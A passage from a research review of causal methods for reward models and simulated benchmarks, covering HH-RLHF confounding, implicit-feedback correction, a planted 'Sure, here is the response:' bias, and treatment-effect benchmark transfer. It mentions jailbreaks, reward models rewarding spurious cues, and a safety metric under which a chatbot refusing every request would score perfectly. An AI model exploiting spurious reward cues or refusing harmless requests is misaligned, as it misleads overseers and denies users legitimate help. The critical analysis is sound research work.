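At ρ = 1.0 the advantage disappears and Base is slightly ahead. This is expected from the overlap condition, since the training data contain no users who want helpful replies but write red-teaming prompts, or the reverse. Removing information about the goal from the shared layers cannot supply those missing preferences. A model that always applied the wrong goal would still be right whenever the two goals favour the same reply, so it would score 55% if they agreed on 55% of pairs. Base's 54.9% is therefore not evidence that it has partly learned the mismatched users'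 preferences.

Part of the decline between ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8 may come from having fewer mismatched training examples rather than from misleading correlations. With a training set of fixed size, the share of mismatched examples drops from 50% to 20%. One could separate the two causes by comparing models trained on 10,000 examples at ρ = 0.8 with models trained on 4,000 at ρ = 0.5, since both sets contain 2,000 mismatched examples. If the larger set gave worse results on mismatched prompts, the additional matched examples would be the cause.

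This is also only partly a test of confounding. A model that leaves out the goal is confounded, as the calculation with 200 users shows. But once a model is given the goal and handles the two groups separately, ignorability holds by construction, as it did in IHDP and the early ACIC contests. The remaining difficulty is overlap, because some combinations of goal and prompt are rare.

### Human labels and GPT-3.5 labels

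A further difficulty is that ρ may change the source of the training labels as well as the strength of the confounding. Siththaranjan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label comparisons by the opposite standard, and mismatched examples need these labels. The description of the dataset suggests that matched examples kept their original human labels. If so, at ρ = 0.5 half the training labels come from people and half from GPT-3.5. At ρ = 1.0 they all come from people, but the mismatched test still measures agreement with GPT-3.5.

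When GPT-3.5 judged replies by the same standard as the human workers, it chose the same reply only 63% of the time. If that rate also held for the mismatched examples, a reward model that had learned the human view perfectly would score only 63% on them. Anthropic's researchers also agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so GPT-3.5 is not unusually bad at the task. But some of the fall in accuracy as ρ rises could reflect the change of labeller rather than confounding. Having GPT-3.5 label every comparison by both standards would remove this problem, because ρ would then affect only which goals go with which prompts.

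The change of labeller threatens the comparison between models less, because it applies to all three at each value of ρ. It could still contribute to the growth in the Adversarial model's lead over Multihead. The type of prompt predicts both the user's goal and the kind of labeller, and a model that relies less on the prompt might perform better for either reason.

It is also unclear how well the "goals" represent what real users want, because Anthropic assigned them as tasks. Red-teaming workers tried to get harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two, and only the later reversal of their choices turned these into a preference for harmlessness. Outside an experiment, someone who asks a chatbot how to rob a bank may well want a useful answer. The link between harmful requests and a preference for harmless replies therefore comes from how the dataset was built, and might be weaker or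 even reversed in real use.

A reward model can also predict users' preferences more accurately without being a better guide to how a chatbot should behave. In half of the mismatched combinations, a user who cares about helpfulness is paired with a red-teaming prompt, and the correct prediction is that this user will prefer the more helpful reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the one trained on harmlessness labels. The developer therefore has to decide separately whose preferences the chatbot should follow.

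### UltraFeedback and limited overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also ran a test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and responses with scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. GPT-4 gave the scores, rating four responses side by side to keep its standards consistent (*UltraFeedback*, 2023). A formula turns the scores into preference labels, so no person expressed the preferences and the correct rule is known exactly. The test examines limited overlap, where some combinations of features are rare in the training pairs, which makes it hard for a model to learn which feature matters. It does not examine confounding, because no user's goal influences both the prompt and the label.

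Suppose the formula always prefers the more truthful response, and in 95% of the training pairs the more truthful response is also the more helpful one. A model that learned to reward helpfulness instead would be right on 95% of similar pairs, but wrong on every pair where the two features disagree. More training data of the same kind would help only by adding more of the 5% of pairs that distinguish the two rules.

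An earlier paper by Kobalczyk and others, *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), works out how such correlations limit what can be learned about a user. Half the users in its example always choose the more helpful response, and the other half always choose the more honest one. Both scores follow a normal distribution, and r is the correlation between them. After seeing one choice, the best possible guess about which kind of user made it is wrong with probability

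1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

A pair of answers helps identify the kind of user only if the two kinds would choose differently. For all other pairs, one has to guess, and half the guesses are wrong. The error from a single choice is therefore zero when the two scores always point in opposite directions (r = −1), 25% when they are uncorrelated, about 37% at r = 0.7, and 50% at r = 1. Good answers tend to be both helpful and honest, so many real comparisons probably contain little information about which quality the user valued.

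### What the simulation supplies

The prompts and replies in HH-RLHF are real, but the experiment provides several things that a developer with ordinary chatbot logs would not have. One is the user's goal, which is known for every example, has only two values and never changes during a conversation. Real users seldom state their goals, may have several at once, and can start out wanting information and end up wanting reassurance.

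A developer could try to infer the user's goal. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* tests this with simulated UltraFeedback users who judge by either helpfulness or honesty, on pairs where the two always conflict. An ordinary reward model scored 50% across these users. A model that first saw ten of a user's choices did nearly as well as separate models trained for each kind of user, but the results were significantly worse when the two standards conflicted in only half of the training pairs. The experiment does not show whether inferred goals would be accurate enough to correct for confounding, because the users' goals were unrelated to their prompts.

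If the goal remains hidden, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine which response is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with a small example. Suppose a brief reply is worth 0 to every user. A detailed reply might be worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, averaging 1, or it might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, averaging −1. Half the users choose the detailed reply in both cases, so the comparisons are identical, but the detailed reply is better on average only in the first case. A more flexible model would not help, as with the two worlds in the previous section.

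Developers can at least look for signs that something is hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a range of values for each reply instead of a single score, and calculated how much of the variation the text explained. In one version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. This measure detects disagreement rather than confounding. In the original HH-RLHF data, where the type of prompt nearly determines the goal, the text would probably have explained much more of the variation, so strongly confounded data could look consistent.

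Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also know the causal structure, because they built the simulation so that the goal influences both the prompt and the label. This causal graph inspired the design of the Adversarial model, which has heads for the goal and a penalty aimed at it. In real data, the important confounder might be expertise, language, mood or something nobody has thought of, and a network built around helpful and harmless goals would not remove its influence. As with the fitted generators, the method may benefit from resembling the process that produced the test data.

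Finally, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train a language model on the rewards to see whether its replies improved. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of replies may not predict this well, because training pushes a language model toward whatever replies earn a high reward, and these can be unlike any in the test set. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) does evaluate the language models trained with its rewards, on mathematical reasoning and open-ended dialogue. Its method also uses gradient reversal, but divides the representation into a causal and a non-causal part and removes information about the reward from the non-causal part. The network must also be able to reconstruct its input, which guards against losing too much information.

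Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make fairly modest claims. They present their experiments as illustrations of how naive reward models fail and how causal ideas can make them more robust, and they contrast the assumptions their framework needs with the way developers usually collect preferences. They also concede that observational data are inherently limited and recommend targeted interventions in data collection, which could include randomising which prompts real users judge. Their results support this advice. The adversarial penalty seems to have helped at ρ = 0.8, where a fifth of the examples were mismatched, but at ρ = 1.0 no change to the model could replace the missing comparisons.

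## Simulated clicks and planted biases in reward-model research

The HH-RLHF experiment created confounding by controlling which goals went with which prompts. Other causal work on reward models usually introduces bias through the ratings or the response text. Some researchers start with a fully rated dataset and hide or corrupt some of the ratings to imitate users who leave patchy feedback. Others insert a meaningless phrase into the preferred responses and check whether the reward model learns to reward it.

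### Learning from copied answers

Users rarely rate a chatbot's answer, but they often copy it, share it or skip it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, a method that trains a reward model on this behaviour. Copying an answer suggests that the user liked it, but a user who doesn't copy it may still have liked it. Someone may copy a good factual answer into a document, yet have no reason to copy a pleasant conversation.

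Let Y* be 1 if the user likes the response and 0 if not, and let T be 1 if the user is inclined to act on a response they like. A copy, Y, requires both:

Y = Y* × T

ImplicitRM trains two networks. One estimates p(x), the chance that a user likes response x, and the other estimates t(x), the chance that the user acts. The method assumes that T and Y* are unrelated once the text is known. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a user liked a response without copying it is then

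w(x) = p(x)(1 − t(x)) / (1 − p(x)t(x))

Suppose p is 0.6. If users nearly always act (t = 0.9), w is 0.13, so a missing copy is good evidence of dislike. If they rarely act (t = 0.1), w is 0.57, so a missing copy is very weak evidence.

The loss for a copied response is −log p(x), as in ordinary training. For an uncopied response it is

−[w(x) log p(x) + (1 − w(x)) log(1 − p(x))]

so the response counts partly as liked and partly as disliked. A matching loss trains t. At each step the program computes w from the current networks, treats it as fixed and updates both networks.

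Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the values of w are correct. But the copy data determine only the product of p and t. If 30% of users copy a response, the data fit equally well whether 60% like it and half of those copy it, or 30% like it and all of them copy it. The two networks are also symmetrical in the objective, so swapping them would not change the fit. Something other than the data and the objective, such as the networks' structure or starting values, must therefore separate liking from copying.

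### How the researchers simulated the copies

All the copies in the ImplicitRM experiments are simulated from three datasets with explicit ratings: HelpSteer (helpfulness scores for about 37,000 responses), UltraFeedback (GPT-4's overall scores), and PKU-SafeRLHF (ratings of the severity of a response's potential harm). The researchers split each score at its median to decide which responses the simulated user "likes", so in PKU-SafeRLHF the user's preferences depend only on the harm rating.

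The simulated user then acts with probability 0.5^(1 − Y*), which is 1 for a liked response and 0.5 for a disliked one. No positive labels are lost at this step, because every liked response would get a copy and a disliked response can never get one, whatever the value of T. The missing copies come from a second step, in which the researchers hide positive labels at random until only a chosen share, α, remains visible. If α is 0.5 and users like 500 of 1,000 responses, the data contain 250 copies, and users liked 250 of the 750 responses with no recorded copy.

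As a result, every liked response has the same chance of a copy, whether it is a factual answer or small talk. Yet the main argument for ImplicitRM is that these chances differ. For data like these, dividing the predicted chance of a copy by α would be enough. The simulation does exactly match two other assumptions of the method, that nobody copies a response they dislike and that positive labels disappear purely at random. So the test is easier than the problem it is supposed to represent. A better test would vary the copying rate by topic, and a harder one would vary it by something that isn't in the text, such as whether the user is working on a document.

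Wang, Yang and colleagues score the reward models against the original labels, using R², the share of the variation in the labels that a model explains. The naive model treats every uncopied response as disliked.

| Dataset | Naive | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

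The lead over the naive model is large but depends heavily on α. On UltraFeedback, it shrinks from about 0.65 when a tenth of the positive labels are visible to 0.10 when nine tenths are. Nobody measured α in a real product, so a developer cannot use the experiment to predict how much improvement to expect.

One of the paper's checks also raises doubts about where the improvement comes from. In one variant of ImplicitRM, the researchers assumed that users liked none of the uncopied responses, which sets w to zero. This makes the preference network's loss identical to the naive loss, so the two should score about the same. On UltraFeedback, however, the variant scored 0.45 and the naive model 0.15. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which of two variants scored 0.45, but the other scored 0.39, still far above the naive model. If the description is right, at least two-thirds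 of ImplicitRM's lead over the naive model on this dataset came from something other than the correction, perhaps different training settings.

### Correcting for mistaken and missing votes

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with clicks, copies and upvotes. Users sometimes give the wrong signal by mistake, and they are more likely to respond when they feel strongly. The method corrects for the mistakes with a loss that allows for errors, and for missing feedback with propensity weights.

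A later paper from an overlapping group, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, gives a formula that shows how a loss can allow for errors. Let μ be the chance that a liked response gets a negative vote and ν the chance that a disliked one gets a positive vote. The loss for a positive vote is

[(1 − ν) × (loss if liked) − μ × (loss if disliked)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and the loss for a negative vote is its mirror image. Suppose μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. A positive vote then counts 1.29 times as "liked" and −0.29 times as "disliked", while a negative vote counts 1.14 times as "disliked" and −0.14 times as "liked". A response that the user really likes gets a positive vote 80% of the time and a negative one 20% of the time. On average the "disliked" parts cancel and the "liked" parts add up to 1, so the errors do no harm. If there are no errors, the formula reduces to the ordinary loss, a property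 that Wang, Pan and colleagues also prove for their own version.

μ and ν are hard to estimate. If 52% of votes on a response are positive, the share of users who like it could be 60%, given the error rates above, or 52%, if there are no errors. Pan and colleagues state that noisy feedback alone generally cannot identify error rates that vary between responses, so their method also needs a small set of clean labels. Researchers running a simulation know which labels they changed, but a company with only its users' clicks would have to pay experts, or ask several people about the same response, to get comparable information.

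Propensity weighting has a similar limitation. Suppose 100 people read the same answer, and 60 like it and 40 don't. Half of those who like it vote, but only a quarter of the others do, which gives 30 upvotes and 10 downvotes. The answer looks 75% popular instead of 60%. Dividing each vote by the answer's overall voting rate of 40% scales the 40 votes up to 100, but 75 of them are still upvotes. The correct weights are 2 for an upvote and 4 for a downvote. To find them, we would need to know how people's chance of voting depends on their opinion, including the opinions of people who didn't vote. Weights based on the answer alone work only if everyone who reads the same answer is equally likely to vote, whatever they think of it.

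This feedback appears to have been simulated too, since the tests of *CausalRM* use HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain ratings rather than click logs. If so, how much we can learn about the weighting from the results depends on whether the simulated users' opinions affect their willingness to vote.

### What the safety gains measure

Wang, Pan and colleagues report that language models trained with their rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Both benchmarks present a chatbot with harmful requests, and HarmBench includes jailbreaks.

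Percentages like these are hard to interpret without the starting score, because papers from the same group usually report relative gains over naive training. For example, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a 23.7% gain on the safety benchmark FFT, where the score rose from 0.217 to 0.268, about five percentage points. With the same language model, its gain on HarmBench was 2.4%, from 0.727 to 0.745.

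The listed WildGuardMix score for *CausalRM* is 0.865. If the reported 49.2% improvement is relative, the comparison model scored only about 0.58. ImplicitRM raised one model's score on the same benchmark from 0.765 to 0.883, a gain of 15.3%. A weak baseline could therefore account for much of the 49.2%, but these numbers cannot rank the methods because the language models and simulated feedback may differ between the two papers.

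The scoring also favours refusal. In the ImplicitRM tests, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 reads each harmful request and its reply and counts a refusal as safe. A chatbot that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get a perfect score. The training rewards came from PKU-SafeRLHF's harm ratings, so these tests mainly show that a reward model with more accurate harm labels produces a chatbot that refuses more harmful requests. That is useful, but it does not show that real clicks can teach a chatbot what its users want.

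In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, the correction also fits the simulated error closely. The researchers flip some of the training labels, and the method discards labels that disagree with those of similar responses. It works best when set to keep roughly the share of labels that were not flipped. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail if the errors look like a genuine pattern. A shared habit among users, such as preferring confident answers, would produce such errors, because similar responses would all have the same wrong label.

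In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues train a reward model directly on real users' reactions, using 186,000 examples extracted from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They don't have to invent a rule for when users respond. But the conversations don't show what silent users thought, so the researchers lack the known answer that makes simulated tests easy to score.

### Planting a phrase

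Reward models can also learn to reward the wrong features when feedback is complete. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes length and formatting as superficial cues that reward models mistake for real causes of quality, such as factual accuracy. Whether a natural cue is superficial is partly a judgement, since a longer explanation may be better and a list may be easier to read. Planting an artificial cue avoids this judgement, because the people who chose between the responses never saw the cue.

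Yupei Yang and others tested a different method, also called CausalRM, this way in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They inserted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the HH-RLHF training data. They had already trained the underlying language model to use the phrase often. In the test data, they inserted it in 30% of each kind of reply, so it no longer showed which reply was preferred.

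If the insertions are independent, the phrase appears in only the preferred reply in 64% of the training pairs and in only the rejected reply in 4%. A model that picked the reply with the phrase in these pairs and guessed in the rest would be right 80% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the unaltered data gets 70.6% of held-out pairs right, so during training the phrase predicts the preferred reply better than the content of the replies does.

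| Reward model | Accuracy with the phrase inserted (%) | Change from unaltered data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| Yang's CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 |

InfoRM compresses each reply into a limited amount of information before scoring it, and Yang's method adds the separate non-causal component. Yang and colleagues specified the phrase to ignore in advance for two other methods, which scored 66.7% and 67.1%. Yang's method received no description of the planted bias, so this test is less circular than the ones with simulated copies.

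The ordinary model's accuracy drops about as much as one would expect if it always chose the reply with the phrase when only one reply had it. Exactly one reply has the phrase in 42% of test pairs, and that reply is the preferred one in half of them. A model that always chose it in those pairs and kept its 70.6% accuracy elsewhere would score about 62%. The average therefore combines pairs where following the phrase gives the wrong answer with pairs where it happens to give the right one. Accuracy on the 21% of pairs where only the rejected reply has the phrase would be more revealing.

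The reason Yang's method resists the phrase is less clear. The same training records could have come from people who liked the phrase, so they don't show that it is irrelevant. Yang's adversarial penalty acts on the non-causal component, so it might even push a predictive phrase into the causal one. The results suggest that compression accounts for most of the improvement. Yang's model beats the ordinary one by 11.4 points, and InfoRM beats it by 7.6. When Yang and colleagues removed the penalties that limit how much information the two components carry, accuracy fell to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

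Compression may work well on a fixed phrase, which is easy to separate from the rest of a reply. Yang and colleagues call the phrase a sycophantic bias, a term that usually refers to telling users what they want to hear. The experiment used a polite opening and did not test agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, which is much more complex because it can take many forms and affect the whole answer.

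### Measuring a bias that is already there

Yang and colleagues tested for length bias without planting one. They grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the average reward in each group. The averages varied little for their model, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to control length. Using only correct solutions is sensible, because a correct solution should not lose reward just for being long.

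However, the solutions in different groups answer different problems. Comparisons do not fix the overall level of reward for each prompt, so a model could give lower rewards to every solution of a hard problem. If hard problems have longer solutions, the model would then appear biased against long answers, even if it never scored a short solution above a long one for the same problem. A more direct test would shorten or lengthen one solution while keeping its reasoning the same.

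A flat reward could also mean that the model has stopped responding to anything. Yang and colleagues checked for this by changing the final answers in the solutions. Their model's rewards shifted more, and more consistently, than those of the other models. This result and the length result together are better evidence than either alone.

The mathematics experiments also include a final test that does not depend on simulated preferences. Yang and colleagues trained language models with the different rewards and counted correct final answers. On the two familiar problem sets, the models averaged 74.0% correct with their reward model, 67.8% with the ordinary one and 72.5% with the best competitor. On five other sets, the figures were 89.6%, 83.1% and 88.5%, respectively. These gains are convincing evidence that the method helps with mathematics, but they do not show which bias it removed.

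For open-ended dialogue, the language model Qwen3-Max compared replies from the chatbot trained with Yang's rewards with those from the ordinary version. On prompts like those in training, it preferred Yang's version in 54.8% of comparisons and the ordinary version in 12.1%, and called 33.1% ties. Two other language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5, also favoured Yang's version. Although people had chosen between the original HH-RLHF replies, only language models judged the new ones. The models' agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one judge, but they may all favour the same styles, which is the kind of bias the method is supposed to remove.

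### A childcare benchmark for agent safety

Researchers have also used simulated ground truth to study the safety of language agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. *CIVeX*, from May 2026, used IHDP to test a safety check for them. Because the true effects are known, researchers can count both the harmful actions a check lets through and the helpful ones it blocks.

IHDP has no hidden confounders, so a good result on it cannot show that the check would detect one. Because the average effect among the treated children is always 4, a rule that always approved the treatment for that group would always be right about whether it helps them on average. A useful comparison would therefore include this rule, along with runs in which the treatment harms them on average.

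The treatment decision in IHDP is also very different from most decisions an agent faces. It involves one yes-or-no treatment and one outcome per child, whereas an agent that manages files or sends messages chooses among many actions, and one action can change the consequences of the next. Success on IHDP can show that a check handles a known causal calculation correctly. To show that the check makes an agent safer, researchers would have to test it on the agent's own actions, including some whose harm depends on facts the agent has not recorded.

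### Where the bias, labels and verdicts come from

People supplied some of the labels behind these tests, but language models or exact answers usually decided whether the trained chatbot had improved.

| Method | Source of the bias | Source of the labels | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImplicitRM (Wang, Yang and colleagues) | Positive labels hidden at random | Ratings in three existing datasets | Refusal of harmful requests, judged by DeepSeek-V3.2 |
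| CausalRM (Wang, Pan and colleagues) | Errors and missing feedback, probably simulated | Ratings in the same three datasets | Safety benchmarks |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | Flipped labels | Ratings in the same three datasets | Safety benchmarks, judged by DeepSeek-V3 |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues), dialogue | A phrase inserted mostly in preferred replies | Human choices in HH-RLHF | Comparisons by three language models, for chatbots trained without the phrase test |
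| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues), mathematics | Whatever biases the data already had, including length | Correct and incorrect solutions | Correct final answers |
| *CIVeX* | Treated children removed from a randomised trial | Simulated outcomes | A safety check for language agents |

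## Whether simulated results hold on real data

Simulated benchmarks can help people choose a method only if the methods that do well on them also do well on real data. Researchers have tested this directly in two fields. In treatment-effect estimation, a recent study compares rankings on benchmarks such as IHDP with rankings on real datasets, mostly from marketing. For years, web search researchers tested corrections for biased clicks mainly on simulated clicks, until the Chinese search company Baidu released a large set of real ones.

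### Scoring estimators without the true effects

*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 estimators on 112 semi-synthetic datasets and five real ones. Fifteen of them pair one of the S-, T-, X-, R- and DR-learners with one of three kinds of prediction model: linear or logistic regression, neural networks, and XGBoost (boosted decision trees). The other four are TARNet, CFR, causal forests and DragonNet, a relative of TARNet that also predicts who gets the treatment. The semi-synthetic datasets are 100 runs of IHDP, ten datasets from the 2016 ACIC contest, one dataset of twins and a simulated version of a large advertising dataset.

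PEHE needs both potential outcomes, so it isn't available for the real datasets. Companies that decide whom to target with an advert or a voucher use observable metrics instead, and three of these test whether a method puts people in the right order. Sort the people in the test data by their estimated effect, largest first. Let D(u) be the average outcome of the treated minus the average outcome of the untreated among the top share u. Then

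Uplift at 20% = D(0.2)

Qini = ∫ u × [D(u) − D(1)] du

RATE = ∫ [D(u) − D(1)] du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. D(1) is the difference in the whole test set, so Qini and RATE measure how much better the method's order is than a random one. Suppose the difference is 5 in the top fifth and 2 overall. At that point the RATE curve has a height of 3 and the Qini curve a height of 0.6, because Qini multiplies the gain by the share of people targeted. RATE therefore depends more on the people at the very top.

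All three ranking metrics depend only on the order of the estimates. A method that overestimates everyone's effect by 5 has a PEHE of 5 but ranks people perfectly, so some disagreement between PEHE and the ranking metrics is natural. A company with a fixed advertising budget mainly needs the order, while a doctor weighing a drug against its side effects needs the size of the effect.

### How the method with the best PEHE ranks people

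For each metric based on simulated outcomes, Panagopoulos took the method that was best on average and looked up its rank under the observable metrics, still on the semi-synthetic data. One of the observable metrics is policy value, the average outcome if everyone with a positive estimated effect gets the treatment. A rank of 1 is best, and picking one of the 19 methods at random would give a rank of 10 on average.

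| Metric used to choose | Method chosen | Rank by uplift at 20% | Rank by Qini | Rank by RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEHE | DragonNet | 13 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Policy value, or error in the ATE | X-learner with XGBoost | 8.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

By this measure, choosing by PEHE is no better than choosing at random. But the first row covers only one method, DragonNet, with its results averaged over three families of benchmarks. By uplift, DragonNet ranked sixth on the ACIC data, 18th on IHDP and about 15th on the twins. Its rank on the twins means little, because all 19 methods have a PEHE of 0.32 or 0.33 there and nearly identical uplift.

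DragonNet's scores on IHDP are also inconsistent with each other. When a method makes the wrong decision about a child, the loss equals the size of that child's true effect, and this happens only if the method's estimate is off by at least that much. The average loss from wrong decisions therefore can't exceed the PEHE. DragonNet's PEHE is 0.65, so its policy value should be within about 0.65 of the best possible. But its policy value is 10.37, while the other 18 methods score between 15.90 and 17.14. The inconsistency probably comes from scores taken from different runs, outcomes on different scales or an error in the code.

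If the low PEHE is the incorrect number, selecting by PEHE would probably have led to the X-learner with XGBoost, which has the better ranks in the table's second row. On the ACIC data, where the X-learner does have the lowest PEHE, it ranks second by uplift and fifth by RATE. The ranks of 10 to 13 are therefore weak evidence that PEHE is a poor selection criterion.

A comparison of the full rankings depends less on one method. Panagopoulos used Kendall's tau, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Mean agreement was 0.355 among the three ranking metrics and 0.256 between them and the metrics based on simulated outcomes. Ignoring ties, about 68% and 63% of pairs, respectively, were in the same order. The gap is very unlikely to be chance (p = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶), but it is small, and 100 of the 111 datasets behind it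 are runs of IHDP. The ranking metrics should also agree with one another to some extent because they all come from the same curve D(u) and share its random errors.

### Which metric the disagreement counts against

Panagopoulos concludes that researchers should stop treating PEHE as the gold standard for choosing a method and add observable metrics. The disagreement between PEHE and these metrics doesn't by itself show that the observable metrics are more reliable. On most semi-synthetic data, PEHE measures the true error, whereas D(u) is an estimate and can be a poor one. For example, the usual IHDP files keep 75 children for testing, so the top fifth is 15 children, only about three of whom received the treatment.

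The estimate can also be confounded, because D(u) is a raw difference with no adjustment for who got the treatment. In the earlier example of 250 young and 250 old people, the treatment adds 2 for everybody, so no order is better than any other. A method that puts the young first gets an uplift of 2, because everyone in its top fifth is young. A method that mixes the ages at random gets 5.6, the confounded difference, so it would wrongly rank well above the first. Treatment is not random in IHDP or the ACIC data either, so the same thing can happen there.

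With simulated data, researchers could calculate the true average effect among each method's top 20% and check whether PEHE or the observed uplift predicts it better. Panagopoulos does not report this comparison, so the disagreement could mean either that PEHE is the wrong target for an advertiser or that the observable metrics measure the right target badly.

### Real data, but little confounding

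Rankings also changed between the semi-synthetic and real datasets when Panagopoulos used only observable metrics. The X-learner and DragonNet had the best average ranks on the semi-synthetic data, while the DR- and R-learners had the best average ranks on the real data. The S-learner with XGBoost was the best single combination on the real data. Panagopoulos tuned the other methods but ran TARNet, CFR, DragonNet and causal forests with default settings, so these four may perform better than their results suggest.

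These results provide little evidence of how the methods handle confounding, because at least three of the five real datasets come from randomised experiments. Randomisation makes D(u) a fair estimate but leaves no confounding for a method to remove. The two Hillstrom datasets record a campaign in which a retailer randomly chose which customers to e-mail, and the Criteo dataset pools randomised advertising tests. Panagopoulos does not state how customers in the fourth dataset, Retail, came to be treated.

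The fifth dataset, NHEFS, is observational. It follows American smokers and compares weight gain between those who quit and those who didn't, so the raw differences are confounded. In Hernán and Robins's textbook analysis of the same 1,566 people, quitters gained about 2.5 kg more than the others before adjustment and about 3.4 kg more after it. A method that adjusts correctly could therefore score worse for disagreeing with the raw difference. None of the study's datasets clearly combines real confounding with a reliable score.

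The best method by uplift also differs across the real datasets: a T-learner with regression for the men's e-mails, a DR-learner with a neural network for the women's e-mails, an S-learner with XGBoost on NHEFS and a causal forest on Retail. On Retail, the DR-learner with XGBoost ranks first by RATE but 17th by uplift. Attributing the poor transfer to simulation would require knowing how well rankings transfer from one real dataset to another. If they transfer just as badly, a real dataset from a different field may be no better a guide than IHDP.

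### The same people with real and simulated outcomes

The Criteo data allow a closer comparison. The real and simulated versions have the same covariates and treatments for nearly 14 million people, but the real version records actual purchases or other conversions, while the other has simulated outcomes. Panagopoulos ran six methods on both versions, only once each because of the computation required. The outcomes have different scales, so results can be compared only within a column.

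| Method | PEHE, simulated outcomes | Uplift at 20%, simulated outcomes | Uplift at 20%, real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-learner, XGBoost | 1,415.7 | 2,601.9 | 5.20 |
| X-learner, XGBoost | 1,415.8 | 2,601.8 | 5.35 |
| S-learner, XGBoost | 1,418.7 | 2,595.0 | 5.25 |
| X-learner, regression | 1,740.5 | 2,031.1 | 5.10 |
| T-learner, regression | 1,740.5 | 2,031.1 | 4.58 |
| S-learner, regression | 1,851.3 | 679.6 | 5.29 |

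Averaged over the metrics based on simulated outcomes, the T-learner with XGBoost ranked first, and the S- and X-learners with XGBoost tied for second. On the real data, the X-learner with XGBoost ranked first, and the T-learner with XGBoost and the S-learner with regression tied for second. Panagopoulos calls this incomplete transfer, which is fair, but the change in first place is trivial because the three XGBoost methods differ by only about 0.2% in PEHE.

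In the detailed scores for the simulated outcomes, PEHE and uplift ranked the six methods in the same order, apart from one tie. The sample was large and treatment was randomised, so noise and confounding may explain part of the two metrics' disagreement on smaller benchmarks, although six methods are too few to be sure.

The methods rank differently on real outcomes than on simulated ones. XGBoost raised the X-learner's uplift by 28% over regression on the simulated outcomes but by only 5% on the real ones, so the simulation exaggerated the value of a flexible model. The S-learner with regression moved from last place to second, probably because the simulated outcomes are continuous, and a linear regression with treatment as one covariate estimates the same effect for everybody, so it can't rank them. Real conversions are yes-or-no outcomes, so the study uses logistic regression for them.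 That model can estimate larger effects for people who were already more likely to buy, and they may well be the people an advert persuades.

### Correcting clicks for position

Search engines use clicks to learn which results are relevant, because paying experts to grade results is expensive. But people click more on results near the top, partly because they never look at the rest. Unbiased learning to rank is the field that tries to remove such biases from click data. Its simplest user model, the position-based model, assumes that people click on a result if they look at its position and find it relevant:

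P(click on document d at position k) = P(looking at position k) × P(d is relevant)

ImplicitRM's model of copied answers has the same form.

Suppose every searcher looks at the first result and a quarter look at the fourth. Document A is relevant to 60% of searchers but appears fourth, so 15% click on it. Document B is relevant to 30% and appears first, so 30% click on it. A model trained on the raw clicks would rank B above A. Inverse propensity scoring divides each click by the probability that the searcher looked at that position, so a click on the fourth result counts as four. This raises A's 15% to 60% and leaves B at 30%, so A ranks above B. The method is a form of inverse propensity weighting in which looking at a result replaces receiving a treatment.

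The probability that users look at a position must also be estimated from the data. If a document always appears in the same position, its clicks determine only the product of the probability that users look at it and the probability that they click once they have looked. Suppose 15% of users click on document A in its usual position, but 60% click when the search engine shows it first. The ratio, 0.25, is the probability of looking at the usual position relative to the first. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) prove in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that such swaps are enough to separate position from relevance if they link all the positions, directly or through other positions. Without swaps, a model can still separate the two approximately if documents with similar features appear at different positions.

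Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on semi-synthetic data. Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2025), in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Take a dataset in which experts have graded documents from 0 to 4.
2. Train a weak ranking model on 1% of the grades and let it order the remaining documents.
3. Let a simulated user look at position k with probability 1/k.
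4. If the user looks, let them find the document relevant with probability (2^grade − 1) / 15, which is 20% for grade 2 and 100% for grade 4.
5. Train the methods on the resulting clicks and score their rankings against the experts' grades.

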